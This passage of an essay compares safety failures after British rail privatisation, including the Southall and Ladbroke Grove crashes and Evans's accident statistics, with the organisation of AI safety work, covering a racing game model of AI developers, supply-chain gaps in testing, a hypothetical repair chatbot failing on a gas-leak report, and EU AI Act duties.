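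The second system was Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which works out a safe speed and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. Both the train and the line had the equipment, and it would have prevented the crash, but nobody had switched it on. British Rail had begun a trial of ATP on this route, and Great Western had not qualified all its drivers to use it. Splitting up British Rail probably mattered here, because the trial now depended on successor companies maintaining equipment and training that brought them little immediate benefit. Cost and low priority explain the lapse about as well, and a hurry to run trains explains it only in that training takes drivers off the roster.

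Less than five months later, the same kind of train, again without working ATP, passed signal SN109 at red on the same main line outside Paddington.

### Ladbroke Grove

On that occasion, 4 February 1998, the express stopped just short of a Heathrow Express train. Mau writes in Railway Gazette that the signals there were hard to read. Low bridges hid them, and the overhead wires installed in 1995 for the Heathrow service made them even harder to see. Because the line curved, a driver had to find his own signal by counting across the row from the left or the right, while the lights appeared and disappeared behind obstructions. The track he was on also changed often.

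On 5 October 1999 Michael Hodder, a driver who had qualified 13 days earlier, took a Thames Trains service past signal SN109 at red and into the path of an express. Both drivers died. Cullen did not think Hodder had knowingly passed a red signal. *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, quotes him as accepting that Hodder believed he had at some stage received a signal to proceed.

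According to the same post, Ian Murphy, a mathematics lecturer at Glasgow University, estimated for the inquiry that SN109 had an underlying rate of two red-signal overruns a year and an 86% chance of at least one in any given year. The 86% follows from the rate if overruns happen independently, because about 13.5% of years would then pass without one.

His rate may be a little high. The eight earlier overruns were spread over about six years, or about 1.3 a year, which gives a roughly 73% chance of another within a year. With either figure, Railtrack should have expected another overrun within a year or two. Each overrun was a precursor to a possible collision, but most end harmlessly, so the chance of a collision was lower than either figure.

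Cullen's findings on the crash do not sort neatly into one explanation:

| Finding | Where it points | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Railtrack repeatedly failed to convene the committee that should have examined the view of SN109 after each overrun | Neither | Railtrack owned the signal and had the duty; Cullen blamed poor management and the lack of any higher check that the committees met |
| It did not act on recommendations from inquiries into a 1995 collision at Royal Oak and the 1998 near miss | Neither, on the direct evidence | The advice had reached the company that could carry it out |
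| A director of First Great Western, the former Great Western Trains, wrote to Railtrack about the signal in 1998 and got no effective response | Division | Her trains faced the danger, but she had no power to move the signal |
| Thames Trains did not teach Hodder about SN109's history | Division, in part | Railtrack knew the record, but Thames was responsible for training its own drivers |
| New wires for the Heathrow service made the signals harder to see | Speed, weakly | The railway added a service to a cramped layout, but this was growth in traffic rather than a penalty for delay |
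| Thames had decided not to fit ATP | Neither | The company judged that the safety benefit did not justify the cost |
| Signallers were slow to react once the train had passed the red signal | Neither | They had too little training for such an emergency and expected the driver to stop |

Cullen called Railtrack's response to the two earlier incidents a "lamentable failure". Railtrack's managers may have neglected the signal because they were busy with punctuality, but the committee would have cost little and its meetings would have delayed no trains. The failure to hold one looks more like ordinary disorganisation. The pressure to keep traffic moving could have mattered more for lasting changes to the layout, which might have reduced the number of trains Paddington could handle.

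ATP on the Thames train would have prevented the collision. A cheaper system, TPWS, was not yet in place. Wilson writes in *Taking control* that TPWS has since greatly reduced the risk from overruns, although it is not fail-safe.

### How work drifts towards an accident

There is little direct evidence that anyone chose punctuality over safety at either crash. That is to be expected under the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's model, in which speed pressure can cause an accident without anyone making such a choice.

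Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) represents an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, costs are too high and the organisation goes out of business. Beyond the second, the workload is too heavy for people to keep up. Beyond the third, the work is no longer safe and accidents follow.

Staff try out small variations in how they do their jobs, so the point moves about at random, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures also push it towards the safety boundary. Managers push it away from the cost boundary, and staff looking for an easier way to work push it away from the workload boundary. Training and safety campaigns push the other way, but they have to continue because the other pressures never stop.

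People can see the financial and workload boundaries quite well, because accounts show when money is short and staff know when they are exhausted. The safety boundary is usually invisible until someone crosses it. Layers of protection can make it even harder to see. If one layer fails and the others hold, nothing happens, and staff take this as evidence that they could manage without that layer.

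This fits Southall well. Before the crash, a train had arrived safely without its warning system, as had trains without Automatic Train Protection (ATP). Each of those journeys depended on the driver noticing every signal, and the record of safe arrivals did not show how little protection was left.

One of Rasmussen's examples, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, shows the same thing within a single company. The ship left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with her bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed had gone to his post on the bridge. Captains had asked for a light to show whether the doors were shut, but the owner had not fitted one. The owner had also urged officers, in an internal memo, to leave Zeebrugge 15 minutes early.

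But Rasmussen also sees danger in dividing the work. The people who designed the ship, planned the port and set the timetable reduced each other's safety margins without knowing it, much as Kemp's train designers and track managers did. On his account, pressures of cost and workload move the work towards the boundary of safe operation, and division makes that boundary harder to see. That would explain why the evidence from the railway so often supports both explanations.

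The model's weakness is that it is very hard to refute. After a crash, an investigator can nearly always find a series of small savings and call it drift. A proper test would measure the safety margin before any crash, for example by counting isolated warning systems each month, and check whether it shrank when targets tightened. The accounts of Southall and Ladbroke Grove contain no such measurements.

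### A race between two AI teams

The railway had deadlines and penalties but little competition, since Railtrack had no competitor and most train companies had their routes largely to themselves. Companies trying to be first with a powerful AI system face a different kind of pressure, because a rival may beat them to it while they are still checking that theirs is safe.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled this as a game in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

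The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, so the losers' precautions make no difference. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

In an example where two teams know each other's capability, Team A has a capability of 0.7, Team B has 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.3, and B could win with any safety level below 0.7. By choosing a level just below 0.7, B would expect a payoff of almost 0.7, against 0.5 from letting A win safely. B would therefore cut safety to overtake A, so A has to cut its own safety to prevent this.

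Once A has cut its safety to 0.6, B gains nothing by overtaking it. To win, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. So A wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the follower can win with a safety level just under *s* − Δ. It gains by doing so whenever

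*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. At full enmity, A's safety in the example falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, A chooses complete safety.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. Its equations give these average chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

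| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Every team's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk in every row. Adding teams usually does too, because the leader's margin tends to shrink. But if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is as low as 0.1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk slightly, from 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two. Greater skill also lowers the risk. With two fully hostile teams that know everything, doubling *μ* spreads the teams further apart and cuts the risk from 67% to 42%.

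Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman write in their abstract that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, a result that surprised them. In their table, risk is lowest when teams know neither, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Whether also learning the other team's capabilities raises the risk further depends on the enmity between them. At half enmity, two teams that know everything run a lower risk than two that know only their own capabilities.

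### Whether rivals can agree to be careful

Both teams in the two-team example also do worse by racing. At half enmity, A expects a payoff of 0.6 and B expects 0.3. If both agreed to take complete precautions, A would still win and get 1, while B would get 0.5. But B could then get almost 0.7 by breaking the agreement. A has no such temptation because it wins anyway, so only B, the team that is behind, needs persuading to keep the agreement.

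Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield take up this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agree that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but they treat the race as something companies and governments can change. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them correspond to a number in the example:

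- **High trust:** each side expects the other to keep its word. The game has no place for this, because the teams choose once and at the same time.
- **Shared upside:** both gain more from cooperating. If A promised B a share of the benefits, so that B got more than 0.7 from A's safe victory, B would have no reason to cheat.
- **Low exposure:** a team loses little if it cooperates and the other does not. A would drop from 0.6 to about 0.35 here, which is a serious loss.
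- **Low advantage:** cheating brings little gain. B gains almost 0.2, so any penalty of 0.2 or more would remove the temptation.
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if neither cooperates. A disaster that ruins everyone meets this condition, provided the teams believe in it.

The game also leaves out most of what restrains an ordinary company. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that customers, liability law and regulators already give AI developers reasons to be careful. They don't think these are enough, because customers often can't judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who didn't buy it. But a developer whose product fails badly may still lose its customers to a slower rival, which can't happen in a game where the first team to finish takes everything.

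The assumption of a single finishing line matters most. If developers release one system after another, a company that cheats this year faces the same rivals next year, who can retaliate or stop sharing research. Competitors usually build trust through such repeated dealings, but these help much less if one company believes that the next system will put it permanently ahead, because it is then back in the one-shot game.

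Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so they had an interest in presenting the industry as capable of cooperation. Their proposals include joint research on safety and opening more of AI development to outside oversight. Oversight would provide a different kind of information from the kind found to add to the danger. In the game, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so a team that is behind knows how much safety it must give up to win. Oversight would show teams how careful their rivals are being, and B can't secretly break an agreement if A can see its precautions.

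## The case that privatisation did not make the railway less safe

The evidence so far comes from a handful of crashes, but an undivided railway has crashes too, as British Rail did at Clapham Junction. Blaming the break-up requires evidence that the railway became more dangerous after it. Andrew Evans, professor of transport risk management at Imperial College London, looked for a rise in accidents and found none.

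### British Rail's record as the yardstick

In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Evans analysed almost every fatal railway accident from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. The railway had been getting safer for decades, so simply comparing the years before and after 1994 would have made the private companies look better than they should. He instead estimated how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had kept improving at the same rate, and compared the private railway's record with that estimate.

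Evans assumes that the expected number of accidents in year *t* is

*α* × *k* × e^(*βt*),

where *k* is the number of train-kilometres run that year, *α* sets the general level of risk and *β* is the yearly rate of change. He fitted the curve to the British Rail years and extended it to 2003. For fatal train crashes, *β* was about −5% a year. By 2003 the private railway therefore needed about 40% fewer fatal crashes per train-kilometre than British Rail had in 1993 just to keep up with the trend.

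Evans also wrote the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which gives these results for the nine or ten years after the break-up:

| Class of accident | British Rail's yearly trend | Expected | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a train hitting a track worker | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and buffer overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
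| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

The figures leave out trespassers and suicides. The standard error indicates how far chance and uncertainty in the trend could shift the difference, and a difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. All four classes had fewer accidents than expected. The differences for accidents to individuals and significant train accidents are too large to put down to chance, but the other two are not.

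One indicator, deaths in train crashes, was worse than expected, at 59 rather than 39.6. Ladbroke Grove accounted for 31 of the deaths. The other eight crashes killed 28 people, an average of 3.5 each, slightly below British Rail's average of 3.7. Evans sees no reason to blame privatisation for the severity of Ladbroke Grove, because British Rail would have been running the same types of train. The excess of 19.4 deaths could also be due to chance, since its standard error is 28.9.

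In 2007 Evans estimated that about 150 people were alive who would have died if British Rail's trends had continued, according to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007). Deaths across his three classes of fatal accident add up to about 118 fewer than expected by 2003, so the estimate of 150 may include later years. The reduction came from accidents to individuals and at level crossings, while train crashes killed more people than expected. A drop in the number of people falling from platforms or being hit by trains is weak evidence about how well the rails were maintained.

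In *The economics of railway safety* (2013), Evans says his results are strong evidence against the claim that privatisation made the railway less safe, but he does not claim that it made the railway safer. He also gave evidence to the second part of Lord Cullen's inquiry, and Cullen accepted that the statistics showed no decline in safety. Cullen still criticised the contractors' training and working hours, which is consistent with the statistics because the average for a whole network can improve while one part of it gets worse.

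### The crashes that didn't happen

Christian Wolmar, a railway writer, argued in his 2001 book *Broken Rails* that neither the Ladbroke Grove nor the Hatfield crash would have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but thinks it proves little. If British Rail had survived, it might have had other crashes, which nobody can now identify. Accounts of particular accidents are therefore biased towards the view that change made things worse. Comparing accident totals is a way to avoid that bias.

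Wolmar also objects to the totals. He told the BBC that nobody can prove British Rail's improvement would have continued at the same pace, and that it might have sped up as technology improved and the public demanded more spending on safety. By a rough calculation from Evans's figures, British Rail would have had to cut its rate of fatal train crashes by about 9% a year from 1994, instead of 5%, to match the private railway, and its rate of fatal accidents to individuals by about 14% a year, instead of 3.6%.

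The first of these is plausible, but the second is hard to believe. For decades, about four fatal collisions every ten years involved a driver passing a red signal. By the time of the OECD report there had been none since Ladbroke Grove, and Evans credits TPWS, the cheap train-stopping system, rather than privatisation. British Rail might well have fitted it too. So Wolmar's objection has some force for train crashes, but very little for the accidents that account for most of the lives saved.

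### Japan and the United States

Evans repeated the exercise for Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987. He counted all train collisions, derailments and fires, whether or not anyone was hurt. Japanese National Railways had also been cutting its accident rate by about 5% a year. If that had continued, its successors would have had 452 accidents by 2006, but they had 331. The difference is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

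A second test allowed for a sudden change in the accident rate at privatisation. It estimated an 18% fall, with a standard error of 10%, which is again just short of significance. Evans also tested the conventional lines separately, in case the growth of the very safe Shinkansen high-speed lines from 5% to 18% of train-kilometres had hidden a decline in safety on the rest of the network. The result was the same.

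Japan's privatisation is a good test of private ownership, but we can learn little from it about fragmentation because the regional companies that took over ran both the track and the trains. Counting accidents also gives no extra weight to severe ones. The Amagasaki derailment of April 2005, which killed 107 people, counts as one of nine train accidents in Evans's figures for that year.

The United States did not divide its railways either. They had always been privately owned, and around 1980 the government let them set their own prices and choose their traffic. The OECD report describes two studies of this deregulation, by Ian Savage and by Clarke and Loeb, and neither found that it increased deaths. Savage's account of the years before deregulation is more useful for Britain. In the 1960s, railways short of money cut investment in their track just as heavier freight wagons arrived, and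 derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. Safety improved once the companies were earning enough to invest and a stronger federal regulator made sure that they did. This supports the view that money and regulation matter more for safety than who owns the railway.

The wider literature is small. Elvik's 2006 review of transport deregulation found 25 usable studies, two of them about railways. Egan and colleagues (2007) searched for work on privatisation in any industry in any OECD country since 1945. From more than 13,000 titles they kept 11 studies, only one of which was about railways, and they concluded that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void". Both reviews relied on an early version of Evans's own study for British railways, so the reviews' agreement with him is not independent support. Of the three countries with suitable long-term figures, only Britain had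 separated its track from its trains.

### Whether contracts made duties clearer

Evans suggested to the BBC that a divided railway might be safer because managers at the new train companies knew that they were legally responsible for safety, whereas in British Rail's operating divisions it had been much more of a headquarters function. A written contract or safety case can clarify a duty that a large organisation leaves vague.

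He offered this as his "sense" of the matter rather than as a finding, and it probably holds best for duties that were written down, which the greasing of wheel flanges was not. The main financial settlement for the track was also vague. According to the National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000), when the rail regulator's office set the charges for using the network in 1995, it did not specify or agree what maintenance and renewal Railtrack would do in return, so it had no baseline for judging the work. The contracts were much more precise about delays, and Railtrack earned £25 million in punctuality bonuses in 1998–99.

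### Too few crashes to tell

Evans's comparison can show that the break-up did not make the railway less safe only if it would have detected a real rise in risk. In *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (2000), he estimated an average of just over one fatal train accident a year. When Cullen reported in 2001, he had about seven years of evidence from the divided railway, a period in which about seven fatal accidents would be expected at that rate.

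If the break-up had raised the risk by half, the true average for those years would have been 10.5 accidents. Accidents that happen independently at a steady rate follow a Poisson distribution, so a railway that averages 7 will quite often have 4 or 10. Under a one-sided 5% test, a rise counts as real only if an unchanged railway would have at least that many accidents less than 5% of the time.

| Accidents in the period | Chance if risk is unchanged (average 7) | If risk is up by half (10.5) | If risk has doubled (14) |
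|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 5.3% | 36% | 74% |
| 13 or more | 2.7% | 26% | 64% |

The test requires 13 accidents, because 12 would fall just short. It would then detect a 50% rise in risk only about a quarter of the time, and it would miss a doubling more than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise would require a period with about 30 expected accidents, or nearly 30 years. The period needed also gets longer as the railway gets safer. *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways* (Evans, 2020) estimates that the rate had dropped to 0.17 fatal train accidents a year by 2019, and at that rate seven expected accidents would take about 40 years.

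Evans's figures for the ten years to 2003 are somewhat more informative, because there were nine fatal crashes against an expected 10.8. If 10.8 was exactly right, a railway with 50% more risk would have had nine or fewer only about 4% of the time. But Evans estimated the 10.8 from 71 earlier accidents, with a standard error of 4. If the right figure was 7, a railway with 50% more risk would have had nine or fewer about 40% of the time.

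The less serious accidents give a much better test. With 1,146 significant train accidents expected, a rise of only a tenth would have stood out, and the number fell by a fifth. This is the best evidence on the sceptics' side, but the count covers all railways in Britain, including metros that had not been broken up. It is also evidence about disasters only to the extent that small and large accidents have the same causes, and a low-speed collision may have little in common with a rail shattering under a train at 115 mph.

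The accident record is also hard to interpret because a company that neglects its track can have a good record for years. The previous rails on the Welham Green curve had lasted 13 years, so trains must have been running on a good deal of track laid by British Rail for much of Evans's period. The National Audit Office warned that signalling, bridges and stations can deteriorate considerably before trains start running late. It also found that delays caused by Railtrack's maintenance and renewal had fallen by 26% since 1995–96.

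### Broken rails as an earlier warning

Broken rails can lead to accidents, and the railway has counted them for decades. They are common enough for a change in their number to show. The figures below come from ministers' answers in Parliament's official record, Hansard (2001) and Hansard (2002).

| Year | Broken rails on Railtrack's network | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 752 | – |
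| 1996–97 | 709 | down 6% |
| 1997–98 | 755 | up 6% |
| 1998–99 | 952 | up 26% |
| 1999–2000 | 919 | down 3% |
| 2000–01 | 706 | down 23% |
| 2001–02 | about 550 | down 22% |

British Rail typically had more than 700 broken rails a year in the 1980s, according to Network Rail. The figures for the first three years in the table therefore look similar to those under British Rail. The number then rose by 26% in one year and stayed high until the year of the Hatfield crash.

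In 1999 the chief inspector of railways, Vic Coleman, reported that a third of the track was declining in quality and that the "margin of safety was being eroded", according to The Independent. The rail regulator told Railtrack that he regarded the number of broken rails in both bad years as prima facie evidence of a licence breach, a minister confirmed in Hansard (2000).

There was no such warning in the number of deaths. Mau counts only two deaths in derailments caused by broken rails between the Hither Green derailment in 1967 and Hatfield, though there must have been well over 10,000 breaks in the 1980s and 1990s alone. Because so few breaks kill anyone, the number of breaks can rise by a quarter without visibly affecting the fatal accidents that Evans analysed.

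Railtrack blamed the rise in broken rails on the large increase in freight traffic. In Hansard (1999), ministers also mentioned the age of the rails and denser traffic. Traffic must account for some of the rise, since passenger traffic grew by 27% and freight by 35% in the roughly four years to early 2000. But traffic grew fairly steadily, whereas rail breaks jumped in one year, and breaks per million train-miles also climbed quickly.

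Evans relied on accidents rather than incidents such as broken rails because a rise in reported incidents can mean that staff have become more careful about reporting. Broken rails are harder to overlook than near misses, so this concern applies less to them. The recorded causes of the breaks are less reliable. Hazell, in *Rail management improvements and the reduction in broken rails since 2000*, thinks that staff blamed many breaks on impurities in the steel when the real cause was rolling contact fatigue, because the broken faces look similar to an untrained eye. Each contractor also kept its own database. Both problems made it hard to find out why more rails were breaking, even though the increase itself was visible.

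### How much of the decay was inherited

Even if the track was getting worse, the break-up may not have been the cause. Much of the track dated from the 1970s and was wearing out at about the same time. Railtrack and Network Rail both called the result a "bow-wave" of renewals, and said that long periods of underinvestment by British Rail had made it bigger. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, sets out this argument and adds that Railtrack's initial funding did not allow for any increase in track renewal.

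Some of the railway's problems also began before privatisation. Mau shows rail breaks per million train-miles rising from 1989, five years before the break-up. Railtrack inherited poor records of the condition of its assets, and the track layout at Ladbroke Grove dated from British Rail's remodelling of 1989–92. The share of track in satisfactory condition or better fell from 90% in 1994 to 87% in 1996, while the government still owned Railtrack, and had recovered to 89% by 1998. Private shareholders can't have caused that fall, although the division of the railway, which had already begun, could have.

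But Railtrack also made decisions of its own. British Rail had never had many grinding machines, and Hazell says that Railtrack cut back further, until in the late 1990s it had a single large one that spent only part of the year in Britain. In the Severn Tunnel, where damp helps to crack the steel, the railway used to replace the rails about every six years. The Independent reported the HSE's finding that this interval had grown in recent years without a full risk assessment. Railtrack's own head of track, David Ventry, named "current poor maintenance" as a key driver of the rise in broken rails, according to *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation*. The rail that shattered at Hatfield was only five years old, so Railtrack had not inherited it from British Rail.

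A general shortage of money does not explain all of this either. The National Audit Office found investment in the network at its highest level for many years, although that included improvements as well as renewals. After Hatfield, Railtrack replaced rails on a huge scale and paid for more rail grinding, and rail breaks fell by about 40% in two years. The network it inherited probably made Railtrack's job harder and more expensive, but the speed of that fall suggests much of the earlier rise in breaks was within its control.

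### What the record rules out

After privatisation, accidents to individuals and minor train accidents both fell well below British Rail's trend, and chance can't explain either fall. These figures make it hard to argue that the railway became more dangerous across the board, and they count against the claim that privatisation increased deaths overall.

The figures are much less conclusive for fatal train crashes, which started the argument. Within two standard errors of Evans's estimate, there could have been anywhere from about 12 fewer crashes to about 8 more in the ten years to 2003 than if British Rail's trend had continued. At least one serious hazard, broken rails, was growing in the late 1990s while the accident totals looked healthy.

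The record also cannot isolate the effect of dividing the railway, because other things changed at the same time. The railway inspectorate had about 35 staff through the 1980s but had grown to about 70 by the end of March 1994, partly to prepare for privatisation, and Britain's rail safety regulator had grown five- or sixfold by the mid-2000s. Evans was therefore comparing British Rail's trend with a divided railway under much heavier supervision. His figures would look the same whether fragmentation did no harm or did harm that the extra inspectors made up for.

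The absence of an AI catastrophe is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. If the true risk were one catastrophe every ten years, there would still be about a two-thirds chance of seeing none in the four years since the launch of ChatGPT. That calculation also assumes a steady risk, but developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so we can infer little about the safety of current models from a year without a catastrophe with the models of 2023.

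## Is AI safety work divided as railway maintenance was?

Accident counts can't yet show whether AI has the railway's problem, so the comparison has to rest on how the two industries organise their work. The crashes raised questions about who understood the dangers, who could inspect the work, who managed hazards that fell between companies, and who could stop the trains.

| Question | Railway after 1994 | AI in 2026 |
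|---|---|---|
| Who holds the safety knowledge? | Contractors held much of it, and Railtrack kept too little to judge them | Developers know most about the models, and deployers know most about how people use them |
| Who can inspect the work? | Railtrack could look at any length of track, but its auditors often couldn't interpret what they found | Each company can fully inspect only its own part |
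| Who owns hazards at interfaces? | Nobody, in the case of wheel and rail | Often nobody, unless a law or contract names someone |
| Who can stop operation? | Railtrack, the train company or an HSE inspector | The deployer, the product company, the cloud platform or the developer, each for a different set of users |

AI safety work compares well with railway maintenance on knowledge but badly on inspection and interfaces. Switching off a faulty AI product is also easier than closing a railway line, but someone must first know that the product is faulty.

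### Developers have kept their engineers

The leading AI developers have kept their expertise in-house, whereas Railtrack let its expertise pass to contractors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do most of their training and safety work themselves, so a tester who finds something odd in a model can usually ask a colleague who helped train it.

AI companies do buy some of what they need from outside suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify business ties in more than 13,000 news stories, press releases and other public documents. It lists Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, as a supplier of training data to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. But those companies still train the models and can test how the data affected them, which should make them better-informed buyers than Railtrack was.

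The map covers about 9,700 organisations. The best-connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of the ties between companies, and about 85% of those that concern models. The map counts publicly reported ties, and the search started from 36 large model developers, which will have made those developers look more central. Cen and colleagues still expect revenue figures to show even more concentration.

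A few developers therefore know far more about the models than thousands of their customers do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says the companies that adapt a model for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. The paper gives three reasons why the organisation using the finished product may never learn how the model tends to fail: suppliers withhold commercially confidential information, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers work together.

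Microsoft paid for that research. The paper argues for extending regulation to suppliers further up the chain, including Microsoft, so the company had no obvious reason to want that conclusion.

Dividing the work also has advantages. *AI Supply Chains* treats it as a normal sign of a maturing industry, because specialisation cuts costs. A housing association can't train its own language model, let alone test one for dangerous abilities. If it couldn't buy a model from a specialist, it would have to do without one or use something worse.

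### A tenant smells gas

Suppose a housing association in Dublin wants a chatbot to take repair requests. It buys one from a small software company that built it on a leading developer's model. This arrangement is ordinary.

1. **The developer tests the model.** Among thousands of other questions, it asks what to do about a smell of gas. The model says to leave the building and phone the emergency line.
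2. **The product company adds instructions, tools and filters.** A tool lets the chatbot read and book appointments, and a filter blocks abusive messages. One instruction is meant to prevent double bookings: if a tenant reports a problem that already has an appointment, the chatbot should remind the tenant of the date. The company tests a gas leak too, using a demonstration diary with no bookings in it, and the chatbot gives the right warning.
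3. **The housing association connects live data.** It links the chatbot to its real diary and checks that tenants see their own appointments and nobody else's.

A tenant who has a boiler service booked for Tuesday writes that there is a funny smell near the boiler. The chatbot finds the booking and reminds her of it.

Every part has worked as its maker intended. The danger comes from combining a model that follows instructions, a sensible rule about double bookings and a diary with a boiler visit in it, and no test had covered that combination. The rails at Welham Green cracked in much the same way, through a combination of design choices that had each seemed reasonable.

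The three parties also see very different evidence. Contracts vary, but this would be a typical pattern:

| Evidence | Developer | Product company | Housing association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model alone | All of it | What the developer publishes or shares | The same, if anyone there reads it |
| Tests of the instructions, tools and filters | None | All of it | A summary, or whatever the contract requires |
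| Checks with the live diary | None | Only what the customer passes on | All of it |
| Tenants' conversations | Some, if it runs the model itself; normally none if a cloud platform runs it | Those it hosts or has permission to read | All of them, if it keeps the logs |
| What happened to the tenant | Nothing | Only what the customer reports | Repair records and complaints |

A developer that runs the model on its own servers normally keeps customers' requests for a limited time to check for misuse, although some business customers negotiate an exception. The tenant's message might pass through this monitoring, but the monitoring is meant to catch people trying to do harm, and a question about a boiler would not stand out. If the message went instead to a private copy of the model, like the one Amazon runs for GOV.UK Chat, the developer would not normally see it.

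The housing association has the best evidence but might still miss the fault, because its log shows a request that the chatbot closed without needing a second visit, which looks like a success. Small organisations may not look at the log at all. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized companies usually have a record-keeping policy but often can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve a particular AI system's logs. This is a practitioner's impression, given without figures. If it is right, some logs will be like the ultrasonic results at Hatfield, which existed but didn't reach anyone who could use them.

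### What tests of the parts can miss

Researchers have begun to describe this kind of fault. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* divides current tests of language models into two groups. Tests of the model measure its abilities, or examine one added part, such as a filter, while leaving everything else alone. Tests of the application check what the finished product does without examining its internal parts. These tests may reveal a failure without showing which part caused it, and they can miss faults that arise only from an unusual combination of parts.

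The paper's example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier supplied by another company labels the combined text a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply based on that label, and the company receives a formal report about what may have been a moment's stress. Publishing the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would not have helped much, because the problem started in the database and the classifier.

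This paper is conceptual, so it can't show how common such faults are. *AI Supply Chains* includes some measurements, but of a narrower problem. Its example is a hiring tool whose developer buys other companies' models to process CVs and reference letters, and has to explain each recommendation. The developer can't examine those models directly, so it must build its explanation from its suppliers' explanations. In both the paper's mathematics and its experiments, the final explanation became less accurate as the chain grew longer or more suppliers fed into it.

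A buyer can also misjudge how good a model is. If a firm buys a model and trains it further on data that, unknown to the firm, overlaps with the developer's own dataset, the model may be overconfident about the cases in both datasets. The firm would have no reason to look for the problem, because it knows its direct suppliers but not everything they used.

Railtrack had an easier task in this respect. Anyone with the right training and enough time could walk up to the cracked rail and see the damage, and Railtrack had the right to send someone. The product company has no right to inspect the developer's model, and the developer has no right to inspect the housing association's diary.

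### What the EU AI Act assigns to whom

The European Union's AI Act gives each party its own duties, which should prevent the kind of confusion there was over greasing wheel flanges on the railway. Under the Act, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the product company is normally the provider of an AI system, and the organisation that uses the system is its deployer.

| Party | Main duties | Dates |
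|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it; for the most powerful models, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage the system's risks, test it, write instructions for deployers, and make logging and human oversight possible | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
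| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents | The same two dates |

The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The deployer's duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26*. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment that delayed them came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Garrigues. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's researchers found only one that had been published by October, on quality management.

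The Act's main safety duties currently fall on developers. The duties that would connect a product company with its customers are still a year or more away.

The Act deals directly with interfaces. A company takes over the provider's duties if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical help it needs. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains this rule but adds that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

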